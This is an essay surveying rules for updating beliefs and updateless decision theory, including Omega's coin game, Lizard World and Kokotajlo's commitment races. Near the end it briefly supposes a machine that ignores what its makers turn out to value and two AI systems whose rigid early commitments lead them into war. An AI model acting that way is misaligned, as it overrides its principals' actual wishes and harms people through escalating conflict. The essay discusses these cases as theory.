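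Another of Meacham's reasons for considering the new rule is that agents make mistakes. Suppose the art dealer wrongly moves to 0.6 instead of 0.8 after a pass, and the painting then passes a second, independent test of the same reliability. If she conditionalises her mistaken credence, she moves to about 0.86. Under the new rule she moves to about 0.94, as she would have without the mistake, because the rule doesn't use the 0.6. Meacham thinks it is reasonable to read conditionalisation as describing ideal agents, who never make such mistakes, but says one might still want a rule that also covers less ideal agents.

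It is less clear what an ur-prior is. Meacham's candidates include the agent's first credences, the credences she should have if she had no evidence, and her standards for weighing evidence. He thinks a version of the third is the most promising.

*person moments make sense of anthropics* argues that Arntzenius's thought experiments, including Shangri-La, don't require any change of belief other than conditionalising on evidence. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) argues against the ur-prior repair's assumption that credences should always match present evidence. He claims that it can be right to keep a belief after losing the evidence that supported it.

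In Schwarz's main example, someone spends a week building an exact duplicate of her own brain in a vat. On Monday she is confident that she is not a brain in a vat. On Friday she switches the duplicate on, and it has the same experiences and apparent memories as her. If her evidence consists only of what she and the duplicate share, it no longer favours either possibility, so a credence that matches it would be about 1/2. Schwarz thinks she should stay confident, because she knew on Monday that the duplicate would exist by Friday and did not see this as a reason to doubt that she would still be an ordinary person.

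He adds that becoming unsure would predictably make her less accurate and cost her money. In a version where she duplicates her whole body and its surroundings, she pays $0.90 on Monday for a ticket worth $1 if she once went to school. By Saturday she thinks she may be the duplicate, who never went to school, and she sells the ticket back for $0.60. She could also use duplication to manipulate her own beliefs. Someone with a worrying lump in her neck could arrange for a hundred copies of herself, all with harmless cysts, and become about 99% confident that her own lump was harmless.

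A defender of matching credences to evidence can call this an unfortunate loss of information rather than a failure of rationality. Schwarz answers that nothing forces the agent to become unsure, since she could keep her earlier belief. In the blog post *Dynamic rationality*, he suggests that he has persuaded few people because most philosophers do not believe in norms that directly connect past beliefs with present ones. He finds their view extremely implausible if evidence means present sensory input, because people would then have to suspend most beliefs about their surroundings whenever they closed their eyes.

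His argument is convincing about the brain in the vat, since nobody interferes with the builder's own head and she can keep her belief at no risk to her accuracy. Shangri-La is harder because conditionalisation looks right from the mountain road but wrong before the toss. Judged from the road, keeping a credence of 1 in heads has an expected Brier score of 0, and dropping to 1/2 has a score of 0.25. Before the toss, however, the traveller has to consider both routes. Suppose the guardians' tampering would leave her certain of heads unless she had resolved to distrust her memories. Trusting them then scores 0 after heads and 1 after tails, for an average of 0.5, while moving to 1/2 scores 0.25 either way.

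### Evidence that overlaps

The traveller's trouble comes from losing something she knew. An agent who loses nothing can still go wrong if the things she might learn do not form a partition. *Updating for Externalists* (Gallow 2018) gives an example related to the Monty Hall problem. Bonnie hides a ball under one of three cups, and a player who thinks each cup equally likely guesses cup 2. Bonnie then lifts an empty cup other than cup 2. The player learns either that the ball is not under cup 1 or that it is not under cup 3. These propositions overlap, because both are true if the ball is under cup 2.

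If the player learns that the ball is not under cup 1 and conditionalises on that, her credence in cup 2 rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The same happens if she learns that it is not under cup 3, so she knows beforehand that her credence in cup 2 will rise. A bookmaker can buy from her, for $2, a ticket that pays $6 if the ball is under cup 2, and sell it back to her for $3 after Bonnie lifts a cup, so she is certain to lose $1.

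Gallow also describes a way to delude oneself, which he takes from Bernhard Salow. Someone who wants to believe that she is popular asks a friend who knows the truth to put the ball under cup 2 if she is popular, and otherwise under cup 1 or 3 at random. The friend then lifts an empty cup other than cup 2. If she starts with a credence of 1/3 that she is popular and conditionalises as the player did, her credence rises to 1/2. Repeating the procedure raises it to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9, whether or not she is popular.

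Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, traces the problem to two conditions that Greaves and Wallace's theorem needs. The propositions the agent might learn must form a partition, and she must be certain that whatever she learns is true. Together these make her certain that she will learn each of these propositions if and only if it is true. The player meets only the second condition, since it can be true that the ball is not under cup 1 even when Bonnie lifts cup 3.

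Schoenfield repairs the rule by having the agent conditionalise on *having learned* the proposition. By "learned" she means learned as the strongest proposition, and exactly one proposition can be the strongest the agent has learned. So the claims "I learned X₁", "I learned X₂" and so on always form a partition, even if X₁ and X₂ overlap. Applying Greaves and Wallace's theorem to this partition shows that her rule maximises expected accuracy. If the agent meets both of the original conditions, "I learned X" and X are equivalent for her, and the new rule agrees with the old one. According to Gallow, Matthias Hild also endorsed the new rule in work from 1998.

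Suppose Bonnie chooses at random when both of the cups she may lift are empty. After she lifts cup 1, the old rule gives cups 2 and 3 a credence of 1/2 each, while Schoenfield's rule gives them 1/3 and 2/3 respectively. The Brier scores for all three cups add up to the following totals.

| Rule | Ball under cup 1 | Ball under cup 2 | Ball under cup 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalise on the lifted cup being empty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
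| Conditionalise on having learned that it is empty | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

A defender of conditionalisation can fairly reply that the player left out some of her evidence. She also learned that Bonnie *lifted* cup 1, and "Bonnie lifts cup 1" and "Bonnie lifts cup 3" do form a partition. Schoenfield doubts that this reply always works. Someone who turns on a radio may learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it could be raining there even if she heard only static. The defender could say that she really learns something about her own experience, such as that a reporter with a British accent seemed to say it was raining. But she could have had that experience without noticing the accent. This defence requires every rational agent to be certain in advance that she will learn only about her own experience and will miss nothing relevant in it.

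Schoenfield's rule requires anyone who learns something to become certain that she has learned it. Philosophers who deny that people who know something always know that they know it may find this unattractive. Schoenfield thinks their best option is to deny that rational updating maximises expected accuracy.

The overlap is also a problem for the Dutch strategy argument. In his paper on Dutch books, Gallow points out that whether an agent is open to a sure loss depends on what else she *might* have learned, whereas conditionalisation, as usually understood, depends only on her prior and what she learned. The argument and the rule therefore conflict if overlapping evidence is possible.

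### Plans that misfire

Schoenfield's rule requires the agent to respond correctly to what she has learned. Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, consider agents who sometimes fail to do this. In their example, someone is waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person through the door is equally likely to be her friend or a similar-looking stranger. She always recognises her friend, but she also mistakes half of such strangers for her friend, and introspection does not help her notice the mistake.

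One might say that her evidence is that this is her friend when her friend walks in, and neutral when a stranger does. Conditionalising would then mean planning a credence of 1 in "friend" for the first case and 1/2 for the second. But half the time that a stranger walks in, she will follow the plan for her friend. Under Schoenfield's rule, she would plan a credence of 1 for her friend and 0 for a stranger, because only a stranger leaves her with neutral evidence. Isaacs and Russell's best plan is 2/3 for her friend and 0 for a stranger. The Brier scores for "friend" show why this plan is best.

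| Planned credence in "friend" | Friend (probability 1/2) | Stranger she takes for her friend (1/4) | Stranger she recognises as one (1/4) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a friend, 1/2 for a stranger | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 1 for a friend, 0 for a stranger | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 for a friend, 0 for a stranger | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1/2 for both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

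Planning to conditionalise on her evidence is worse than planning to ignore whoever comes in. The figure of 2/3 is best because the person is her friend on two-thirds of the occasions when she takes someone for her friend.

Overlap does not always have this effect. In another of Isaacs and Russell's examples, an agent glances at an unmarked clock whose hand has twelve possible positions. She guesses its position and is equally likely to be right, one step too low or one step too high. Suppose her evidence is that the hand is at its actual position or one of the two beside it. These sets of three overlap, but the best plan is still to conditionalise on them. Her expected Brier score, summed over the twelve positions, is then 0.67. Schoenfield's rule would require her to be certain of the exact position, since no two positions give her the same evidence. The expected score of that plan is 1.33,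 which is worse than the 0.92 she would get by not looking.

In Isaacs and Russell's kind of model, something plays the usual role of evidence exactly when the agent's guesses depend perfectly on which cell of some partition is true and do not depend on anything else within the cell. The best plan is then to conditionalise on the true cell, so conditionalisation is again a special case. Gallow's rule similarly allows for the chance that an agent will respond to evidence she does not have, and it agrees with conditionalisation when her evidence settles what her total evidence is.

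The woman in the café could reach 2/3 by conditionalising on "I take this person for my friend", but Isaacs and Russell reply that she need not have any opinion about her guess, which may be only a device for calculating the best plan. Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, agrees that it might be better not to speak of her "evidence" at all, but finds the model of guesses unhelpful. He also distinguishes imperfect senses from imperfect reasoning. The woman is not irrational for having trouble with faces. Isaacs and Russell describe a man whose evidence supports a credence of 0.9 that his brother will get into a music school, but who can only manage credences of 0, 0.5 or 1. Schwarz would say that one of these may be the best he can do, but that all three are wrong.

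### A cloth by candlelight

Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965 that experience can change credences without making any proposition certain. His example is a cloth seen by candlelight. Suppose a draper starts with credences of 0.3 that it is green, 0.3 that it is blue and 0.4 that it is violet. The cloth looks green, and his credences change to 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. He has not become certain of any proposition about the colour, so he has no such proposition to conditionalise on.

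Jeffrey's rule handles this by averaging. If experience changes the agent's credences in the cells e₁, e₂ and so on of a partition to ε₁, ε₂ and so on, then her new credence in any claim H should be

P(H given e₁) × ε₁ + P(H given e₂) × ε₂ + ...

Suppose the draper thinks he has a 40% chance of selling the cloth tomorrow if it is green or blue, and an 80% chance if it is violet. Before he looks, his credence in a sale is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56. Afterwards it is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42. If the light had been good enough to make him certain the cloth was green, the blue and violet terms would have been zero, and his credence in a sale would have been P(sale given green) = 0.4. Conditionalisation is therefore the special case in which one cell of the partition has credence 1.

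Jeffrey's rule does not specify where the new weights come from, which can lead to mistakes later. Suppose the draper learns that the candle had a green glass shade. He had always thought the shade was irrelevant to the colour of the cloth, and it remains irrelevant after the update because Jeffrey's rule preserves his credences given each colour. Conditionalising on the discovery therefore leaves his credence in "green" at 0.7, when it should fall.

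He could avoid this by conditionalising on exactly how the cloth looked. Suppose he thought that a green cloth had a 56% chance of looking like that, a blue cloth a 20% chance and a violet cloth a 3% chance. Conditionalising on the look would also give him 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, and discovering the shade would matter, because it makes a green look more likely whatever the cloth's colour. But he may have no way to describe the look precisely, and he probably had no earlier opinion about how likely it was. For an agent with an imperfect temperature sensor, Schwarz proposes adding "imaginary" propositions to the agent's credences. Each state of the sensor makes one of them certain, and this fixes the weights for Jeffrey's rule. The agent still conditionalises, but on a proposition that need not describe any fact about the world or about her.

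### Evidence with a prior credence of zero

Suppose the dealer was certain that the laboratory would report either a pass or a fail, and it reports "inconclusive". To find P(genuine given inconclusive), she would have to divide by her prior credence in "inconclusive", which is zero, so conditionalisation gives no answer. She could try to avoid the problem by giving some positive credence to everything she might learn, but this is impossible if there are too many possibilities. If a pointer can stop at any point on a continuous dial, she cannot give every point a positive credence without the total exceeding 1.

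Economists have looked for rules that cover such cases because, in some games, the outcome depends on what players would believe after a move that everybody was certain nobody would make. In *Inertial Updating*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) propose that an agent who learns E adopts the credence function closest to her prior, by some measure of distance, among those that make E certain. This rule can give an answer even when her prior credence in E was zero.

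One of their measures produces a two-stage rule. The agent conditionalises her prior unless E had zero credence, in which case she conditionalises a second, reserve set of credences. The dealer would need reserve credences about how often genuine and forged paintings give an inconclusive result. Dominiak and colleagues show that this rule is a special case of an older proposal by Roger Myerson, which is a special case of their own.

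Whether conditionalisation still holds when E had positive credence depends on the measure of distance. It does for a family of measures that Dominiak and colleagues describe, but not for ordinary Euclidean distance, which divides the credence lost from the excluded possibilities equally among those that remain. Of the possibilities that a pass leaves open, the dealer had 0.4 on "genuine" and 0.1 on "forged". Euclidean distance would split the other 0.5 equally and give her 0.65 and 0.35, whereas conditionalisation would give her 0.8 and 0.2. The zero-credence cases give her no reason to adopt Euclidean distance, since other measures handle them and agree with conditionalisation in all other cases.

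### Hypotheses nobody had thought of

The dealer might also think of a new hypothesis. Suppose that after the painting passes, she has a credence of 0.8 that the artist painted it and 0.2 that it is a forgery. Then it occurs to her that one of the artist's pupils might have painted it in the same studio. She has not learned that anything is true, so she has nothing to conditionalise on, and she had no prior credence in the new hypothesis.

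*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) extends Savage's theory of expected utility to such cases. Its example is a planner who chooses a site for a nuclear power station without having thought of tsunamis. From six axioms about preferences, Dietrich derives the rule that credences in the old possibilities should change in proportion. If the dealer assigns a credence of 0.25 to the pupil, she should reduce the other two from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.15, which keeps their ratio at four to one. Dietrich notes that the rule is similar to what other economists call "reverse Bayesianism". The name fits because, if the dealer later rules out the pupil and conditionalises, she returns to 0.8 and 0.2.

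The rule does not determine how much credence the new hypothesis should get. It is also most plausible when the new idea doesn't affect how the old ones compare. If the dealer had instead realised that the laboratory's test might be worthless for paintings of that period, keeping the ratio at four to one would be hard to defend. When an agent's awareness stays the same, Dietrich's axioms reduce to Savage's, so his theory agrees with the standard one in the cases the standard one was meant to cover. Ur-priors might also solve the problem of new theories, but not if they are the dealer's first credences, which did not cover hypotheses she had never thought of. They would have to be something like standards for weighing evidence that already apply to those hypotheses.

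A related problem arises when she has thought of every hypothesis but not of all her evidence. She may have an opinion about how likely the painting is to be genuine given that it passed the test, but none about how likely it is given that a laboratory with a new letterhead reported the pass on a wet Tuesday. *Defeasible Conditionalization* proposes a rule that lets her conditionalise on only part of her evidence, as people surely do all the time, when she lacks the credence she would need to conditionalise on all of it.

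### Maximum entropy

Most of these repairs keep conditionalisation for the cases where it works. In *Deconstructing Dynamic Dutch Books* (Williamson 2012), Jon Williamson, who defends a form of objective Bayesianism, says he has identified four ways in which conditionalisation can fail, and that the principle of *maximum entropy* should override it where the two conflict. Under this principle, the agent should adopt the most evenly spread credences that her evidence allows. Entropy, −(the sum of p × log p), measures how evenly they are spread and is highest when they are equal.

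Conditionalisation and maximum entropy often agree. If an agent spreads her credence evenly over some possibilities and then learns that the truth lies in a smaller group of them, conditionalising leaves her credence evenly spread over that group, as maximum entropy requires. They can disagree when she learns something about probabilities. In a puzzle from Bas van Fraassen, a soldier gives a credence of 1/4 to being in each of four areas, two in Red territory and two in Blue. Headquarters then radios her that *if* she is in Red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in the first Red area. Maximising entropy subject to this constraint raises her credence that she is in Blue territory from 0.5 to about 0.53.

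By symmetry, her credence would also have risen to 0.53 if headquarters had given odds of three to one for the second Red area. If she knew that she would hear one of these messages, she could have foreseen the rise, and a bookmaker could profit from it as he does from Bonnie's player. An agent who conditionalises on which message she hears cannot be sure that her credence will rise, because her prior is an average of her possible posteriors, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

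Williamson accepts that avoiding conditionalisation can expose an agent to a sure loss over time. He thinks Bayesians must accept conditionalisation, give up on any universal formal rule for updating, or doubt that such a loss matters much. He takes the third option and says that few others do.

One of Williamson's arguments for discounting sure losses concerns a juror who knows that a competent prosecutor will present no evidence against the prosecution's case. If the juror is sure that her credence in guilt will not fall, then any rise exposes her to a sure loss, which seems absurd. A commenter on his post replies that this cannot happen to a juror who conditionalises. Her prior is the weighted average of her possible posteriors, so if no evidence she might hear would lower her credence, none would raise it either. A real juror expects a strong case, so a weak one should lower her confidence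 even if every item in it points towards guilt. This reply seems right, so the example does not support discounting sure losses.

### Omega's announcement

Nesov's agent meets all the conditions that fail in these cases. She learns "tails" with certainty from an honest speaker, she had given it a credence of 1/2, and heads and tails form a partition. She can tell which result she heard, and she forgets nothing. She comes closest to breaking a condition by never having thought of the game until Omega described it. But once she does, heads and tails are still equally likely, and the announcement then rules out heads.

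So none of the repairs would give an agent who chooses by her posterior a reason to pay. She gives heads zero credence whether she conditionalises an ur-prior on her evidence or conditionalises on having learned "tails". Jeffrey's rule would make a difference only if she thought she might have misheard, and an agent who paid for that reason would also overpay for the worthless ticket.

In the other cases, critics want to replace the posterior with one that is more accurate or less open to exploitation by a bookmaker. In Omega's case, once the coin has landed tails, no credence in heads is more accurate than 0. A person can therefore accept or reject the proposed repairs to conditionalisation whether or not they would pay Omega.

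Shangri-La is the case most like Omega's game. If the traveller moves to 1/2 on arrival instead of trusting her memories, she loses 0.25 in accuracy after heads and gains 0.75 after tails, the same amounts Alice stands to lose and gain in the card game. On the mountain road she already knows that the coin landed heads, so anyone who still wants her to move to 1/2 is judging her by a plan made before the toss. But the guardians, rather than a predictor, connect the two routes, by leaving her with the same apparent memories either way. When she has to settle on a credence, she may be unable to tell which route she took, whereas an agent who has heard Omega say "tails" knows how her coin landed.

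## What it costs to choose by the prior in every problem

An agent can pay Omega without giving up conditionalisation, because she only has to choose by her prior in that one gamble. Some defenders of paying want her to choose by it in every problem. Under their rule, she fixes the plan that is best under her prior and carries it out whatever she observes, without ever re-evaluating it.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* makes this rule look as if it has almost no drawbacks. Parfit's hitchhiker would have gained by committing herself beforehand to pay the driver, but nobody can foresee every situation like hers. The essay therefore proposes a single "great commitment", made as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It presents this as loyalty to one's past self rather than a claim about which acts are rational. It calls the commitment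 good by definition, but leaves for later what "good to have committed to" means. Whether a commitment is good depends on whose credences are used to judge it and at what time, and most of the rule's drawbacks come from having to specify both.

### No-mega

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a second being called No-mega. It is as trustworthy as Omega, and it pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to give Omega the $100. Suppose a magic box has a number p written on it. When the agent opens the box, No-mega comes out with probability p. Otherwise Omega comes out, tosses its coin and plays the usual game. Before she opens the box, her two plans have these values:

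Pay Omega: (1 − p) × 4,950

Refuse Omega: p × 10,000

Paying is the better plan only if p is below 4,950 / 14,950, or about 0.33. (One commenter's answer of 9/29, about 0.31, treats the cost of paying as $1,000.)

Suppose p is 0.4, and Omega appears and announces tails. The agent now knows that No-mega isn't coming. But if she chooses by the prior, she still refuses to pay, because the plan to refuse was worth $4,000 in expectation and the plan to pay only $2,970. An agent who chose by the posterior would also refuse, but this agent refuses because of $10,000 that she knows No-mega won't give her. If she updated on Omega's arrival but not on the coin, she would pay.

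Some commenters thought No-mega stops mattering once Omega appears, because Omega's existence is then certain and No-mega's is still very unlikely. Another replied that No-mega still counts if the agent keeps her old prior, and that if she uses what she knows now, she also knows that the coin landed tails. Most arguments for paying rely on a standpoint in between, which includes Omega's arrival but leaves out how the coin landed, and the rule gives no reason to choose that standpoint.

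Outside the story, nobody has a number to read off a box. One can also imagine a third being, with probability q, that pays $10,000 to anyone who *would* pay Omega. Paying is then the better plan when

4,950 × (1 − p − q) > 10,000 × (p − q).

If the two extra beings are equally likely, they cancel out and she should pay. Otherwise her plan may depend on which one she initially thought more likely, and nothing she sees later can correct it.

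### Whose credences, and from when

Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, reports spending a week talking to many proponents of updateless decision theory (UDT) without finding agreement on how far back the agent should go for her prior. On the strongest view, which Wyeth thinks may be the original one, she should go back as far as possible, even to before she existed, in case somebody studied her design when deciding whether to create her. She would then be planning with only the knowledge of the universe that pure reason can establish.

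Wyeth regards a prior that captures nothing about reality as simply a mistaken belief. Ordinarily, the mistake fades as evidence comes in. If one dealer starts with a credence of 0.01 that a painting is genuine and another starts at 0.5, both will be above 0.999 after the painting passes ten independent tests. In a separable problem, their acts will converge too, even if they choose by the prior, because the best plan already responds to the tests. In other problems, dealers who choose by the prior can come to believe the same things and still act differently for ever.

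The evidence-free credences that Meacham prefers might remove such differences. But in practice, whoever describes the problem has to specify those credences. Demski (*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, 2024) points out that in Nesov's story the coin landed tails. To conclude that an updateless agent pays, a theorist must first turn this story into a prior that makes heads and tails equally likely.

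Even the coin's fairness is hard to define, since the coin in fact lands one way and the probability of 0.5 describes somebody's ignorance. Demski suggests counting a toss as fair if the agent can naturally see it as one of a series in which about half the tosses land heads, with no other pattern she could exploit.

She could use today's credences to avoid choosing with as little knowledge as a newborn has. But once Omega has announced tails, today's credences give heads no weight, so she is choosing by the posterior again.

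### Learning which problem one faces

Demski argues that an agent also has to learn which decision problem she is in. When we say that an updateless agent pays Omega, we assume that she has learned a fair amount about the world, that she has good evidence she is facing Omega, and that nothing else in her prior affects the choice. The last assumption is hard to satisfy, because an agent who must learn what kind of world she lives in needs a broad prior, with some credence in many strange worlds.

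In his example, the agent starts with a credence of 1/2 that she will end up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they reward anyone whose plan is to choose by the posterior everywhere else. If their reward is larger than what Omega offers, she will refuse Omega on Earth, even if she has looked around and become certain that she is not in Lizard World.

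The probability can be much smaller, and the example doesn't need Omega. Suppose the dealer started with a credence of one in a million in a world where lizards reward anyone who, on Earth, would decline to buy a painting that had passed its test. Her usual plan of buying only after a pass is worth $300. If the lizards' reward is worth more than about $300 million to her, the best plan under her prior is never to buy. She will then turn down every painting that passes, however sure she becomes that there are no lizards. Her problem is no longer separable, because she gave some credence to a world where her payoff depends on what she would do on Earth.

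In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one commenter asked whether this is a problem for everybody, since an agent who updates might also start with a high credence that a god who never intervenes in this life rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski replied that an updateless agent has both that problem and the lizard problem. The two cases also differ in that the person who avoids apples acts on something she still believes, whereas the dealer acts on a hypothesis she is sure is false.

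Another commenter pointed out that lizards who reward an act may be balanced by others who penalise it. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case. He now claims only that such possibilities will probably often influence the agent more than her knowledge of her surroundings, unless someone designs a broad prior to prevent this. This weaker claim seems right. An exact balance would be a coincidence, and if there is no limit on how much a reward can be worth to her, even a slight imbalance can outweigh that knowledge.

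A defender of the general rule can answer that the agent departs from what is best in her actual situation only when she has a good reason. Demski imagines a critic making this objection and replies that "prior reason" is not the same as "good reason". Judged by her prior, the dealer has an excellent reason to leave the painting, but that prior was poor, and she has since found this out.

### Letting the prior catch up

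One remedy Demski considers is a condition he calls Eventual Learning. At any time, the agent chooses by the credences she had at some earlier time, and that earlier time moves forward without limit.

Suppose she always chooses by the credences she had a year earlier. If Omega plays Nesov's game with her now and then, using a new coin each time, those credences reflect what she had learned about Omega by then but not how the latest coin landed, so she pays. Once she has been sure for a year that she is on Earth, she stops taking lizards into account.

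The delay becomes costly if Omega keeps using the same coin. In another of Demski's examples, Omega asks an agent for $100 every week for ever because a single toss landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid her $10,000 for each week she would have handed over the $100. Under the original prior, each week's payment is worth the same $4,950, so a fully updateless agent never stops paying and hands over $260,000 in fifty years. The agent who stays a year behind pays about 52 times and then stops. Before the toss, and without discounting later payments, her plan is worth about $257,000, while paying for fifty years is worth about $12.9 million.

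Demski expects readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week. One commenter compared the case to a single game in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. The comparison is good because nothing the agent learns from week to week bears on whether the first payment made sense. Demski agreed that the example mostly persuades people who already share his view, and he now prefers Lizard World. He uses Eventual Learning to show that updateless agents can fail to learn, but he doesn't endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

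Before the toss, an agent who stays a year behind would prefer to rewrite herself so that she kept paying. Demski replies that nobody has proved that a fully updateless agent would keep her own rule either. One commenter doubts that she would, because her later choices might be correlated with facts that her present choice is not, and she may not want those facts to influence what she does. Demski thinks a proof would have to assume that the environment responds only to what an agent does, not to how she decides. This assumption is much like Yudkowsky and Soares's condition for a fair problem.

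### Possibilities that come to mind late

*Open-minded updatelessness* deals with possibilities that, unlike the lizards, were missing from the agent's prior. In that essay, Macé, Clifton and SMK (2023) call an agent *closed-minded* if she keeps to her plan when she thinks of something new. An *open-minded* agent asks what prior she should have had at the outset if she had been aware of everything she is now, and then follows the best plan under that prior.

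Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice gets 3 if she dares and the other driver swerves, 2 if both swerve, 1 if only she swerves, and −6 if they crash. The other driver is a predictor who moves first, after forecasting how she would respond. He will swerve if she plans to dare whatever he does, which gets her 3, but he will dare if she would swerve on seeing him dare, which gets her 1.

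There may also be crazy predictors, who dare whatever they forecast. If Alice's prior credence that she faces one is c, her plans have these values:

Always dare: 3 × (1 − c) − 6 × c = 3 − 9c

Swerve if he dares: 1

Daring is the better plan if c is below 2/9. But suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare, sees the other driver dare, and only then realises that he might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she carries on and crashes. If she is open-minded, she swerves if she decides that c should have been 0.5, but still dares if she decides that it should have been 0.1, because daring is then worth 2.1. An agent who chose by the posterior would swerve in either case, since the other driver has already dared.

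An ordinary predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If he foresees that his daring will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, he will dare, and she will get 1 instead of 3. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both follow the plan that is best under her revised prior and avoid such exploitation. She could keep her old plan whenever revising it would make her exploitable, but they think this gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. When c is 0.5, keeping the old plan means following one worth −1.5 instead of one worth 1.

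A commenter objected that an agent who can revoke a commitment gives up value. In the replies to *Open-minded updatelessness*, its defenders answer that she gives up no expected value by the prior she now thinks she should have had. That answer is fair, but she has still abandoned her original plan, and consistency was the main attraction of never re-evaluating it. Perfect consistency may be impossible, though, because if she learns of a rule that forbids the act she had planned, her old plan no longer specifies what she should do.

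The original idea also allowed an agent to revise her prior after reflecting on how priors should be set. A dealer could then decide that lizards had never deserved a one-in-a-million chance. But the proposal needs a way to distinguish deciding that a hypothesis never deserved any credence from discovering that it is false. If an agent who hears "tails" could decide that she should have given heads a credence of zero all along, she would just be choosing by the posterior. Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should set her prior, so they don't settle how to draw this distinction.

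### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) gives a more definite rule. It divides the prior into hypotheses and treats the choice of a plan as a bargain between them. If there is no agreement, the agent does what she would have done if she had updated. Otherwise, among the plans that are at least as good as this fallback according to every hypothesis, she chooses the one with the highest product of the hypotheses' gains over it.

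In Demski's example, a machine has credence 1/2 that its makers value puppies and 1/2 that they value rainbows, and it can quickly find out which. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if the makers value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. Finding out first and then making what they value has an expected value of 95, while always making rainbows has an expected value of 50. An updateless machine will therefore find out what they value.

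Now suppose that whichever thing the makers value, they value it just as much in the universe where the other hypothesis is true. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, while matching the product to the universe is still worth 95. An updateless machine will therefore make rainbows even after discovering that its makers love puppies. Demski's rule prevents this because, under the puppy hypothesis, updating is worth 90 and always making rainbows is worth nothing.

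One commenter thought that rainbows are the right answer if the makers' values really have this form. Demski replied that this is true if the even odds represent what the makers want, but not if the odds represent ignorance about what the makers truly want.

The idea is harder to apply to Omega. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying loses $100 under the tails hypothesis and gains nothing under it, so no bargain is possible and the agent refuses. In his 2024 essay, Demski imagined that paying might be part of a larger bargain. In a rough illustration, an agent starts with $500, Omega will ask her for $100 five times, and she maximises the product of her final wealth after heads and her final wealth after tails.

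| Times she would pay | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

She pays twice and then stops. The rule in *Geometric UDT* also fails to guide her if any plan that does better under one hypothesis does worse under another. A plan that is no worse under either then gains nothing under either, so the product is always zero. Demski admits this and thinks someone can probably improve the rule.

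### A digit of pi

Omega can play the same game without a coin. Suppose it uses the trillionth digit of pi, which it picked without regard to whether that digit is odd or even. The agent can't work out the digit and has a credence of 1/2 that it is odd. Omega tells her that it is odd, which counts as tails, and asks for $100. The expected value of paying is again $4,950, but this time the digit could never have been even.

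In the discussion of Demski's essay, one commenter would pay in all the coin games but leans towards never paying in this one. A later review of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* makes a similar distinction and recommends that agents rely on their priors about physics but learn about logic. Wyeth describes Dai's theory as updateless about mathematics too. Wyeth sees the elegance of this but objects that someone might follow a foolish plan for ever because she was once wrong about mathematics.

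The first decimal digit of pi is 1. Presumably nobody would pay Omega $100 because of what it would have done if that digit had been even. But the agent once didn't know this digit either. Anyone who treats it differently from the trillionth digit has to explain why her credences from before she learned the trillionth count and her credences from before she learned the first do not.

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these questions, sees a general trade-off. If the agent lets her acts depend on the digit, she does better in any problem where the digit itself matters, as Good's theorem about free information suggests. But when a predictor rewards her for what she would have done had the digit been different, she does better to keep her acts independent of it, which Soto calls coordinating with her counterfactual selves. She can't get both advantages by learning everything first and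 then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on what she had learned.

Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information. She learns the digit and responds to it as her past self would have wanted. Ignorance would be better only if somebody punished her for learning it. Soto agreed, because his trade-off concerns only what her acts depend on.

An example from the discussion of Demski's essay supports Yudkowsky. One envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation would show which is which. An updateless agent does the calculation and opens the right envelope if she has enough time, and otherwise leaves both closed.

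A version of Soto's point still holds, since there is no rule, independent of the agent's prior, for deciding which information her acts should depend on. Another difficulty is that finding the best plan requires calculation. A person with limited time must act on the results of some calculations to choose any plan at all, so she cannot be updateless about everything she works out.

### Commitment races

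The incentive to settle on a plan early can also lead to conflict. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Kokotajlo observes that the first driver in Chicken to throw her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver sees this and swerves. So each driver wants to commit before learning what the other has done. Becoming updateless is attractive for the same reason, because it is like making many commitments at once.

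Suppose two such drivers, with the same payoffs as Alice, are each 90% confident that the other will swerve. Daring has an expected value of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 6 = 2.1, and swerving has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. Daring is the best plan under their priors, so both commit to it and crash. A driver who waited to see the other's commitment would have swerved and got 1.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies but disagree slightly about what counts as bullying, and they end up at war. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself.

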